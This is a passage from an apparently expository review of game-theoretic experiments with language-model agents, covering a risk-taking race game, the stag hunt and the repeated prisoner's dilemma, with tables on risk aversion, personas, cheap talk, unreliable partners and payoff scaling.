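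The rival's last move was a better predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. In one analysis, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had played Unsafe as after the rival had played Safe. Position in the race also mattered, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both had played Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. That effect was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out people's first-round choices. In a simpler analysis that did not account for the combination of both players' last moves, leaders were if anything slightly more likely to play Unsafe, perhaps because playing Unsafe had put them ahead.

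These findings came from exploratory analyses. In the preplanned analysis, which gave each pair its own baseline, the effect of the rival's move was less than half as large and not quite statistically significant. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs, with both members of some pairs playing Unsafe often throughout.

### Whether models can follow the race

*Humans Are More Diverse* appeared a month later and put language models into the same game. It first checked whether a model could follow the race, using 685 answers from the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

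| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a round | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

This pattern is a problem for anyone who wants to give such a model a target. To take risks when behind and play safe when ahead, an agent has to know which it is, and this model was usually wrong about that. Some of the problem is arithmetic, since accuracy rose from 52.1 to 75.6 per cent when the prompt included a verified calculation. The harness can easily provide the current total, the number of rounds left if known, and what the safe action would earn by the end.

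Help with the arithmetic can also change how a model plays. When the researchers added a card listing the immediate effects of each action, the share of Unsafe choices rose from 52.0 to 60.8 per cent, while average earnings barely changed (42.8 points without the card and 42.2 with it). The two rates' intervals overlap, so the rise may be partly chance. The card covered only one round, in which Unsafe always looks better, and did not show how long the race would last. A progress report limited to the current round could lead an agent to take risks that don't improve its result over the whole game.

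The researchers audited only this one model, so the test doesn't show how well the stronger models in the main experiment understood the race.

### Seven models, six personas and up to five players

Without a persona, the seven models ranged from 17 per cent Unsafe choices in the first five rounds (GPT-5-nano) to 83 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). Claude Sonnet 5 was at 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 at 33 and people at 56. The rates at each level of maximum risk are more informative. For the five models with published figures, and for people from the second round on, they were:

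| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0 | 80.1 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8 | 70.8 | 62.6 |
| People | 64.0 | 55.8 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7 | 49.6 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |

GPT-5-nano's choices hardly change with the level of risk, although it looks cautious. At 10 per cent risk, always playing Safe against an Unsafe rival earns 5.4 points, while playing Unsafe would earn 61.2. The Gemini models become more cautious as the risk rises, but they still often choose Unsafe at 90 per cent, where two players who always choose Unsafe earn 6.8 points each and two Safe players earn 59.

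Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its overall Unsafe rate of one-third suggests that it also played Safe when the risk was 60 per cent. Since each model played against a copy of itself, this is close to the best joint result that two players can get at each risk level if they stick to one action. But a copy is an unusually reliable partner, so the result doesn't show how Opus 5 would respond to a rival that kept playing Unsafe.

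People also varied much more than the models did. A clustering program sorted 760 records of play into eleven common patterns, and people's records appeared in all eleven. Every Opus 5 record fell into two of them, and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

Moving from the most cautious of the six risk personas to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 61 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 5 and by 82 in Claude Opus 5. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano also played races with three to five companies, which show how personas affect an agent that has fallen behind. With no persona, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33 per cent when last, in line with a target rule. With the two most cautious personas, it played Unsafe much less often in both positions, but still more often when last (12 per cent) than when leading (6 per cent).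 With the two boldest personas the pattern reversed, to 63 per cent when leading and 50 per cent when last. The researchers suspect a selection effect, because a copy that plays Unsafe more often is more likely to be in the lead.

GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly changed with its position. With no persona, it played Unsafe 84 per cent of the time when leading and 87 per cent when last. With the cautious personas, it played Unsafe 3 per cent of the time when leading and never in its nine decisions from last place. Nine decisions are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is what one would expect if the model treated caution as a fixed instruction, with no requirement to make progress.

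The Unsafe rate did not consistently rise or fall with the number of players. GPT-5-nano's rate was 16 per cent with three players, 27 with four and 22 with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. Extra players also change the incentives, because Safe players who tie must split the prize more ways. With three players and a maximum risk of 60 per cent, each earns 36.3 points over nine rounds if all play Safe, but a player who switches to Unsafe alone can expect 46.2. So among players who stick to one action, mutual safety is unstable with three players at that risk level, although it is stable with two.

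## The stag hunt: when the safe choice gives up cooperation

At some levels of risk in the race game, each company does best by matching its rival. The stag hunt has the same structure with simpler payoffs. Players get 3 points each for hunting stag together, 2 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. Hare is the safe choice, but if both players choose it, each earns one point less per round than if both had hunted stag.

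### Two ways to rank the equilibria

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways of comparing equilibria. One is payoff dominance. An equilibrium payoff-dominates another if no player gets less in it and at least one gets more. Hunting stag together payoff-dominates hunting hare, since each player gets 3 instead of 2.

Risk dominance compares equilibria by how much each player would lose by being the only one to switch. A player loses 1 point by switching to hare when both are hunting stag, and 2 points by switching to stag when both are hunting hare. Multiplying the two players' losses gives 1 × 1 = 1 for the stag equilibrium and 2 × 2 = 4 for the hare equilibrium. Hunting hare is risk-dominant because its product is larger.

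A quicker test for risk dominance in a symmetric game like this one is to compare the average payoffs when the partner is equally likely to hunt either animal. Stag then earns 1.5 on average and hare earns 2, so hare is risk-dominant. If a shared stag earned each player 5 points, stag would average 2.5 and become risk-dominant. A maximin agent would still hunt hare, because hunting stag could earn nothing.

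Despite its name, risk dominance doesn't depend on anyone disliking risk. Both tests use average payoffs, and even a risk-neutral agent has good reason to hunt hare if it knows nothing about its partner.

Theorists have disagreed about whether players in the stag hunt should choose the payoff-dominant or the risk-dominant equilibrium. Harsanyi and Selten originally favoured the payoff-dominant one, but Harsanyi switched to risk dominance in 1995. Some models of large populations support the later view. If players usually choose the best reply to recent play and rarely make random mistakes, the population spends almost all its time in the risk-dominant equilibrium. If players instead copy whoever is doing well, the population can settle in the payoff-dominant one.

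### How sure an agent has to be

A risk-neutral agent needs a two-thirds chance that its partner will hunt stag, and risk aversion raises this threshold. With constant absolute risk aversion, a chance of *p* is enough when

*p* ≥ [1 − exp(−2*a*)] / [1 − exp(−3*a*)].

For *a* = 0.5 per point, the threshold is 0.632/0.777, or about 0.81. An agent that sees a 75 per cent chance of its partner hunting stag will therefore hunt hare, giving up a quarter of a point on average. The threshold approaches 1 as *a* grows, and under maximin the agent hunts stag only if it is certain that its partner will too.

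One agent's threshold also affects its partner's choice. Suppose two players each think the other is 75 per cent likely to hunt stag. If both are risk-neutral, they both hunt stag. But if one has *a* = 0.5 and the other finds out, the second player should expect its partner to hunt hare and hunt hare too, although its own attitude to risk hasn't changed.

Larger groups make the problem harder. If the hunt succeeds only when all four players hunt stag, and the payoffs stay the same, a risk-neutral agent still needs at least a two-thirds chance of success for hunting stag to be worthwhile. If the other three choose independently and are equally likely to hunt stag, each must do so at least 87 per cent of the time.

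### The value of one trial

In a repeated game, the agent can also learn what kind of partner it has by hunting stag once. Suppose the partner either always hunts stag, with probability *q*, or always hunts hare, and the agent sees only its own payoff. The agent then learns nothing about its partner by hunting hare, because the payoff is 2 either way.

With *n* rounds left, hunting hare throughout earns 2*n*. If the agent tries stag once, it can continue when the trial works and switch to hare when it fails. That earns 3*n* with a willing partner and 2(*n* − 1) with an unwilling one. The trial is worthwhile when

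3*nq* + 2(*n* − 1)(1 − *q*) ≥ 2*n*, which simplifies to *q* ≥ 2/(*n* + 2).

Trying stag is worthwhile if the probability that the partner is willing to cooperate exceeds two-thirds with one round left, but only one-sixth with ten. An agent that never tries stag may play the whole game without learning that its partner was willing.

Risk aversion limits how much a longer game helps. The table shows how likely a willing partner must be for one trial to be worthwhile, if each rule applies to the total payoff over the whole game.

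| Agent | One round | Ten rounds | A hundred rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 67% | 17% | 2% |
| *a* = 0.1 per point | 70% | 26% | 18% |
| *a* = 0.5 per point | 81% | 63% | 63% |
| Maximin | Never | Never | Never |

The agent with *a* = 0.5 values a gain of 100 points barely more than a gain of 10, and it loses 2 points from a failed trial in either case. So telling such an agent that the game will be long does little to make it try.

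Most experiments with language models show the agent its partner's past choices, so the agent can hunt hare in round one and switch to stag in round two if its partner hunted stag. This beats trying stag immediately unless *q* is above two-thirds. But it only works if the partner hunts stag without encouragement, and a cautious partner may also hunt hare while waiting to see what the agent does.

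Suppose a willing partner hunts hare until it sees the agent hunt stag, and hunts stag from then on. In a ten-round game, the agent can hunt stag in round one, hunt hare in round two while it watches the partner, and hunt stag for the other eight rounds if the partner has switched. This trial earns 26 points with a willing partner and 18 with an unwilling one, while hunting hare throughout earns 20. On average, the trial does at least as well as hunting hare throughout if the partner is at least 25 per cent likely to be willing. Two agents that each wait for the other to start will hunt hare for all ten rounds.

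A designer can let an agent try stag and still keep it safe by limiting its total loss. Hare guarantees 20 points over ten rounds, so an agent allowed to finish 2 points below that can try stag once, which a maximin agent can never do. If the trial works, the agent can keep hunting stag, and every two successes make up for another failure.

A trial can be within the limit and still not be worthwhile. If the chance of a willing partner is only 10 per cent, a trial in the first version of the game averages 19.2 points, so the agent should still hunt hare. The limit must also suit the payoff table, because if a hare were worth 3 points, a limit of 2 would rule out every trial.

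### Agents told to avoid risk

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards by trial and error, experimenters can set risk aversion directly. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) varied it in a stag hunt. The less risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag and earned about 60 points as a team, while the most risk-averse settled on hare and earned about 20. The cautious agents kept more of their earnings when their partner behaved erratically, but they had earned less to begin with. A team earning 60 points would have to lose two-thirds of them before doing worse than a team earning 20.

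A single sentence in the prompt can have a similar effect on a language model's choice. In *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, Justus and Baber (2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B on 15 positions on a five-by-five grid. The prompt offered 5 points for catching the stag with the other hunter and 1 for a hare, and gave each hunter's distance from the animals. In the paper's printed example, adding "You are risk averse" to the prompt changes the answer from stag to hare. Labelling the models risk averse or risk seeking moved both in the intended direction. Even without a label, Mixtral chose hare in 95 of 150 answers.

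A cautious agent can give up a lot under these payoffs. If we ignore the distances, a risk-neutral agent should go for the stag if there is more than a 20 per cent chance that its partner will too. For an agent with *a* = 0.5, the threshold is 43 per cent. The prompt didn't give the odds of the partner cooperating, so the label could have changed the model's expectations about its partner as well as its attitude to risk. Each position was also a separate question, so the models could not try the stag and learn from the result.

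Models also differ when nobody tells them to be cautious. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) places models in high-stakes scenarios based on classic games. It reports that they vary widely in how often they choose the risky cooperative action in stag hunts, and that coordination often fails as a result.

### Messages before play

Talking first can sometimes spare players a trial that lowers their payoffs. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't change the payoffs and commits nobody to an action. Cheap talk can still be informative in the stag hunt, because a player who plans to hunt stag wants the partner to know, and a player who plans to hunt hare has no reason to lie if hare yields the same payoff whatever the partner does.

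Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, ran a stag hunt with groups of four agents. If all four hunted stag, each got 10 points. Otherwise, those who hunted stag got nothing. An agent that hunted hare got 3 points whatever the others did. Groups of four different models had a cooperation rate of zero without messages and 96.7 per cent when each agent could first broadcast one word. In groups made up of two pairs, each pair from one model family, the rate rose from 52.2 to 100 per cent. The most common word was "stag".

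A rate of zero is very cautious, since a risk-neutral agent needs only a 30 per cent chance that the other three will all hunt stag. The prompt may have contributed by describing the hare payoff as the "safe, low-risk outcome", but that phrase appeared with and without messages, so it doesn't explain why messages helped. Messages also let agents start hunting stag in the same round. When a hunt needs four players, an agent that tries stag while the others wait will fail, even if all of them are willing.

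In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) found that messages had more uneven effects on four small models. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds together, and in half the games each player sent one sentence before every choice. The prompt called the actions A and B and didn't name the game. Players got 5 points each if both hunted stag and 1 each if both hunted hare. If they chose differently, the hare hunter got 3 and the stag hunter got nothing.

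| Model | Stag rate without messages | Stag rate with messages | Points per round without | Points per round with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.9% | 92.4% | 2.61 | 4.57 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 57.2% | 85.7% | 2.40 | 4.22 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 86.5% | 86.2% | 4.12 | 4.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.9% | 92.3% | 4.40 | 4.55 |

With these payoffs, stag is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant, because a one-third chance that the partner will hunt stag is enough to make it worth choosing. Falcon and Gemma usually hunted stag without exchanging any messages, which left little room for improvement.

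Without messages, most Qwen and Granite agents alternated between A and B, which suggests that their low rates were not due to caution. Qwen changed its action from one round to the next 93 per cent of the time, and Granite 80 per cent. Messages reduced these figures to 10 and 15 per cent, so much of their benefit came from ending the alternation, which had little to do with trust. In a replay of recorded decisions from all four games in the study, even a few irrelevant sentences about the sky and grass lowered Qwen's predicted switching by 7 percentage points, compared with 13 for the partner's real message.

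The same Qwen model had no such trouble in a much more demanding stag hunt. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten copies of the model played for 20 rounds without exchanging messages. An agent scored 12 points for hunting hare, and 20 for hunting stag only if all ten did so. If the agents chose independently, a risk-neutral agent would hunt stag only if it expected each of the other nine to do so at least about 94 per cent of the time. Yet the groups coordinated on stag almost regardless of how much they could see of one another's past choices.

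Several differences could explain this. The prompt named the actions "stag" and "hare", which might have cued the textbook story about cooperation, and it described the stag reward as far larger than the hare reward. The agents were also identical, so whatever made one choose stag would probably affect the others in the same way. Madmoun and Lahlou's mixed groups lacked this advantage, and agents from different companies would lack it too.

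### When partners are unreliable

Messages that help agents cooperate can also mislead them. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) replaced one agent in the four-player game with payoffs of 10, 3 and 0 with a program that always said "stag" and always hunted hare, so the hunt could never succeed. The other agents chose stag 98 per cent of the time in round one. This fell to 43 per cent in round two and was still 38 per cent in round five.

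Nearly all the persistence came from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B. After the first betrayal, Qwen switched to hare for the rest of the game in 2 of 15 trials and Llama in 3 of 13, while Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 did so in every trial. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 2.42 points per round, compared with 0.45 for Qwen and Llama.

This is good evidence for keeping a safe option and using it. Hunting hare throughout would have earned 15 points over five rounds. Trying stag once and then switching would have earned 12, which means giving up 3 points to find out that the group contains a liar. The models that kept hunting stag earned only about 2 points. A loss limit of 3 points would have let them try stag once and prevented their later losses.

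An agent may also do better by hunting hare when reports are wrong for reasons other than deceit. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in groups of identical agents. In the main setting, a stag hunt succeeded if at least three of five agents joined it. Each stag hunter earned 4 points if the hunt succeeded and none if it failed, while a hare hunter always earned 2. The agents chose in turn and could read the earlier choices. The program secretly reversed some agents' choices, both in the public record and in the result, and wrote new justifications to match.

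When the program reversed one agent's choices, the hunt succeeded 97 per cent of the time. When it reversed four, the hunt succeeded 12 per cent of the time, although the agents' original choices would have made it succeed in 78 per cent of rounds. Most of the drop therefore came from the reversals and not from a loss of trust. The agents whose choices the program left alone earned 1.70 points per round with three reversed agents and 1.44 with four, less than the 2 they would have earned by hunting hare.

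The agents took the evidence into account. Liu and colleagues compared their choices, across all the group sizes, with a simple rule. Under this rule, an agent takes the share of stag reports so far in the round as the chance that each other player will hunt stag, and hunts stag if doing so has the higher expected payoff. The rule matched 83 per cent of choices overall, but only 62 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. In the five-player game, an agent following the rule hunts stag once the share of stag reports reaches about 39 per cent, so it can see many bad reports and still hunt stag. The prompt also asked the agents to help the group reach the best equilibrium, which may have kept some of them hunting stag after a selfish player would have stopped.

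Playing safe is harder to justify when a partner is unreliable only some of the time. In another condition, El Mir and colleagues had the lying program hunt hare in half the rounds. If the other three agents had always hunted stag, each would have averaged 5 points per round, well above the 3 points for a hare. Instead they gradually moved away from stag, and by round five they were choosing it 48 per cent of the time. Over the whole game they averaged 2.37 points, less than if they had all hunted hare from the start. Models that switched to hare still earned more than models that kept hunting stag, because by then the hunt was unlikely to succeed. Switching was therefore reasonable for each agent given the others' caution, even though all three would have scored higher if they had kept hunting stag together.

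Some agents choose hare before anyone has betrayed them. In two later groups, GPT-4o hunted hare in the first round in 8 of 13 games and 4 of 14 games. In one case all the players had said "stag", but GPT-4o, in its written reasoning, treated differences in capitalisation as a possible sign of uncertainty. Hare happened to be the right choice because the group did contain a liar. In an honest group, the same choice would cut the four players' combined payoff from 40 points to 3.

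A prompt can also create this kind of suspicion in a group with no liar. When El Mir and colleagues told agents that they could see messages only from their two neighbours, all four hunted stag in 5 per cent of rounds. When they hid the same messages without saying so, and removed the number of players from the prompt, all four hunted stag in every round. El Mir and colleagues attribute the difference to agents worrying about players they can't see. But the prompt that disclosed the restriction also included an instruction to consider what the unseen players might have said, and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" That question may have caused some of the drop in cooperation.

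## Reciprocity as a limit on losses in the prisoner's dilemma

An agent that cooperates with a defector in the prisoner's dilemma gets 0 points instead of the 1 it would get by defecting. If it keeps cooperating for ten rounds, it loses 10 points, but if it stops after the first betrayal, it loses only 1. Reciprocal strategies cooperate with partners that cooperate and stop when they don't. For a cautious agent, these strategies differ mainly in how much they can lose to an uncooperative partner.

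### Five responses to betrayal

Always-defect accepts no loss at all. It guarantees 1 point per round, the security level, but it never gets mutual cooperation from anyone.

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It won Robert Axelrod's 1980 tournament of strategies, as Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) recount in *Nicer Than Humans*. After a betrayal, tit-for-tat defects until the partner cooperates again, and it earns 5 points in the round when the partner does. The partner can betray it again only after that round, so tit-for-tat finishes at most 1 point below what constant defection guarantees, however long the game and whatever the partner does.

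Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects, then defects for the rest of the game. It also limits losses to 1 point, but it gives the partner no way to restore cooperation. GPT-4 played like this in Akata and colleagues' experiment.

Generous tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, except that it sometimes cooperates after a defection. Each time it does this, it loses a point if the partner defects again, so the possible loss grows with the length of the game.

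Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last action if it earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1. Against a constant defector, it switches every round, so it loses a point every second round throughout the game.

### Ten rounds with two kinds of partner

Suppose every partner plays either always-defect or tit-for-tat, and the agent can't tell which in advance. Against an always-defect partner, tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9, while always-defect gets 10. Against a tit-for-tat partner, tit-for-tat gets 30 and always-defect gets 14, the same totals as against the unforgiving partner described earlier.

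If a share *q* of partners reciprocate, tit-for-tat averages 30*q* + 9(1 − *q*) and always-defect averages 14*q* + 10(1 − *q*). Tit-for-tat therefore does better if more than 1 partner in 17 reciprocates. The table gives the same calculation for the other strategies, including a generous version of tit-for-tat that forgives a third of defections.

| Agent's strategy | Against always-defect | Against tit-for-tat | Reciprocating partners needed to beat always-defect |
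|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 10 | 14 | n/a |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 30 | 6% |
| Grim trigger | 9 | 30 | 6% |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 6 | 30 | 20% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 5 | 30 | 24% |

A maximin agent still picks always-defect from this list, because its worst case is 10 points rather than 9. The agent could also use suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. This strategy never averages below 1 point per round, because it always collects 5 points from a cooperating partner before that partner can exploit it. It earns 32 points from a partner that always cooperates. However, it cooperates only after its partner has, so two suspicious players defect for all ten rounds. A suspicious player and an ordinary tit-for-tat player alternate in defecting, and each earns 25 points instead of the 30 they would earn by always cooperating.

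A partner that knows which round is last also has an incentive to defect in it. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* reports that models became more likely to defect late in its ten-round games. A tit-for-tat agent whose partner defects only in round ten still earns 27 points, so the risk of a late defection is a poor reason to defect from the start.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

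Tit-for-tat treats an accident like a betrayal. Suppose both players use the same strategy and one of them defects by mistake in round three.

| Strategy both players use | Player who slipped | Other player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 17 | 17 | 34 |
| Tit-for-tat | 26 | 26 | 52 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (average) | 30 | 27.1 | 57.1 |

After a single mistaken defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other for the rest of the game, and two grim-trigger players soon defect permanently. Two win-stay lose-shift players return to cooperating after one round of mutual defection. With generous tit-for-tat, each round after the mistake has a one-in-three chance of ending the retaliation.

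If mistakes keep happening, two tit-for-tat players eventually reach all four outcomes equally often and average 2.25 points each per round, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins. Rarer mistakes delay the decline but don't change the long-run average.

An agent should limit how often it forgives defection. A partner that defects once and then cooperates gets 5 points for the defection, then 3 if the agent forgives it or 0 if not. Cooperating in both rounds would have earned it 6. If the agent forgives with probability *g*, the partner gains by defecting when 5 + 3*g* is more than 6, so *g* should not exceed one-third. At exactly one-third, a partner that defects once averages 30 points, the same as it would have earned without the defection.

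An agent should forgive defections if its partners are mostly well-meaning but error-prone, but not if it often meets constant defectors. Against a constant defector, the generous agent scores 3 points less than tit-for-tat over ten rounds. Against a copy of itself that defects by mistake in round three, it scores 1.1 points more than tit-for-tat would in the same position.

### When another round is only likely

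Many experiments replace the known last round with a chance *d* of another round after each one. As shown earlier, it is then an equilibrium for both players to use grim trigger if *d* is at least 0.5. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for any game in which some outcome is better for everyone than a one-round equilibrium.

But an equilibrium only shows that cooperation is worthwhile for a player who is sure of the partner. Now suppose the partner may use either grim trigger or always-defect. The agent's possible totals are:

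| | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner uses always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent uses grim trigger** | 3/(1 − *d*) | *d*/(1 − *d*) |
| **Agent uses always-defect** | 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*) | 1/(1 − *d*) |

Above *d* = 0.5 this is a stag hunt in which the players choose strategies for the whole game. Grim trigger is risk-dominant if it does at least as well when the partner is equally likely to use either strategy. Adding up each row and multiplying by 1 − *d* gives

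3 + *d* ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d* + 1, which simplifies to *d* ≥ 0.6.

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo proposed this threshold in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2011). Unlike the equilibrium condition, it depends on the payoff for cooperating with a defector. If that payoff were −3 instead of 0, cooperation would still be an equilibrium when *d* is at least 0.5, but risk-dominant only when *d* is at least 0.75.

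More generally, grim trigger beats always-defect when the chance of a grim-trigger partner is at least (1 − *d*)/(3*d* − 1). This threshold is 50 per cent at *d* = 0.6 and 14 per cent at *d* = 0.8. At *d* = 0.9, where a game lasts ten rounds on average, it is again exactly 1 in 17, or about 6 per cent.

Fontana and colleagues summarise experiments by Dal Bó and Fréchette in which 70 to 90 per cent of people's strategies resembled always-defect when another round was unlikely and the temptation to defect was large. When games were expected to last longer and the temptation was smaller, people were more forgiving and tit-for-tat explained more of their play.

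### How much caution is too much

These thresholds assume a risk-neutral agent. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion over its total payoff needs more reciprocating partners before it will try tit-for-tat, and a higher chance of another round before it will cooperate.

| Agent | Reciprocating partners needed over ten rounds | Lowest *d*, if the partner surely uses grim trigger | Lowest *d*, if grim trigger and always-defect are equally likely |
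|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 6% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| *a* = 0.1 per point | 16% | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| *a* = 0.5 per point | 83% | None | None |
| Maximin | Never | None | None |

If the partner is certain to play grim trigger, averaging exp(−*a* × total) over all possible game lengths shows that the agent prefers cooperation when *d* ≥ exp(*a*)/(1 + exp(−2*a*)), where *d* is the probability of another round and *a* is the agent's risk aversion. Once *a* passes about 0.38 per point, no value of *d* is high enough to make cooperation preferable. The game might end after one round, leaving a cooperator with 3 points instead of 5, and a very cautious agent gives that possibility more weight than the large totals from a long game. A fixed length removes this risk. If the agent is sure that its partner will play tit-for-tat for exactly ten rounds, it prefers the 30 points from always cooperating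 to the 14 from always defecting, however cautious it is.

Caution favours defection for maximin agents and for agents with strong risk aversion. It usually doesn't for a mildly cautious agent, since tit-for-tat risks 1 point, compared with always defecting, for a chance to gain 16. A progress requirement strengthens the case for reciprocity. An agent that needs 15 points in ten rounds can't get them by always defecting against either kind of partner, but tit-for-tat gets 30 with a partner that reciprocates.

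There is little evidence from people. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Lönnqvist and colleagues in which emotionally stable people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma. Attitude to risk mediated that effect, and personality predicted choices only when people played for real incentives. The obvious interpretation is that anxious people avoid the risk of being betrayed. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race game, by contrast, people's choices among gambles did not predict their play, although both actions in that game were risky.

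### Early models and strategies written in advance

Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against partners that cooperated with a fixed probability. None of the models tended to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving when the partner defected in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds, but Llama 3 defected often unless the partner always cooperated.

These models are now old. Forgiveness also had no strategic value in that experiment, because a random partner doesn't respond to reward or punishment, so defecting is always the better choice. With the payoffs used here, cooperating with a partner that defects 30 per cent of the time earns 2.1 points per round and defecting earns 3.8. The results therefore can't show whether a model tolerates the right amount of betrayal, only how much it tolerates.

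In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked models for a complete strategy instead of one move at a time. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote aggressive, neutral and cooperative strategies in plain language, and GPT-4o turned them into code. The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds with the same payoff table as here. A designer can read and test such a strategy before using it, so its loss limit is much easier to check than that of an agent that makes a new decision every round.

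The neutral and cooperative strategies turned out to be nearly the same. Both usually began by cooperating and then roughly followed tit-for-tat. The aggressive ones usually began by defecting. With the simplest prompt and no errors, the average points per round were:

| Strategy and partner | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative with cooperative | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Cooperative with aggressive | 1.55 | 1.41 |
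| Aggressive with cooperative | 2.09 | 1.42 |
| Aggressive with aggressive | 1.81 | 1.56 |

From these averages, the cooperative strategies do better than the aggressive ones if at least 22 per cent of partners are cooperative when GPT-4o writes the strategies, or 9 per cent when Claude does. When Willis and colleagues had the models criticise and rewrite their strategies, or first described the game as a real-life situation, the cooperative strategies earned more against both kinds of partner. The models were apparently better at writing reciprocal strategies than aggressive ones. The aggressive strategies also did badly against 11 standard strategies written by people, although Willis and colleagues note that they might do better against other opponents.

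### Removing the risk of betrayal

Newer models mostly defect when a game is played only once. *CoopEval* tested six model configurations, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games where each player gains by not cooperating. In single-round play, all except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The prompt told the models to maximise their own points, which in a one-round prisoner's dilemma means defecting, so this result is not evidence of caution.

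Tewolde and colleagues then added four arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. Under repetition, the same players play together each time, with an 80 per cent chance of another round. Under reputation, players get a new partner each round and see that partner's record. Under mediation, players can let a third party choose for them. Under a contract, they agree on payments that depend on what each player does. The results below are averages over the four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

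| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with the record of partners' partners | 0.23 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

The two most successful arrangements, mediation and contracts, can also remove the loss that a cautious agent tries to avoid. A mediator can cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never yields less than the security level. A contract can raise the guaranteed payoff above that level. If a player who defects on a cooperator must give the cooperator 3 points, then with the payoffs used here the cooperator ends up with 3 points and the defector with 2. Cooperating therefore guarantees 3 points, so even a maximin agent would choose it. Unlike repetition, a contract requires someone to enforce the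 transfer.

Reputation worked worst, perhaps because records are hard to interpret. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that extra detail may become clutter and warns that other versions of the arrangements could rank differently. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced the others, the result under repetition rose to 0.99. Cooperation was beneficial under repetition, but some of the original models were bad at achieving it.

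Changing the chance of another round from 70 to 80 to 90 per cent made little difference in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models averaged 1.86, 1.77 and 1.84 points per round, where mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection 1. This is less surprising given *CoopEval*'s payoffs, which make cooperation an equilibrium when the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent, and risk-dominant from about 67 per cent. All three values tested are above both thresholds, so a test at 40 or 60 per cent would reveal more about whether models respond to the odds of another round.

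*CoopEval* also had GPT-5.2 read the models' written reasoning and mark which of 15 possible reasons, including risk aversion, appeared in it. The most common were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues list five reasons that models almost never gave, such as competitiveness and dislike of inequality. Risk aversion is in neither group. Uncertainty about other players appeared in the reasoning for 58 per cent of decisions under reputation, so models do write about strategic risk. But a model can mention a risk without acting on it, or act cautiously while writing only about its payoff.

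### Stakes and personas

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the best choice for a risk-neutral agent. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this scaling in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, using five models, ten payoff scales and five languages. Each model played ten rounds against itself, with the number of rounds announced and the payoffs described as penalties. The penalties ranged from a hundredth of the baseline to a thousand times it.

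| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
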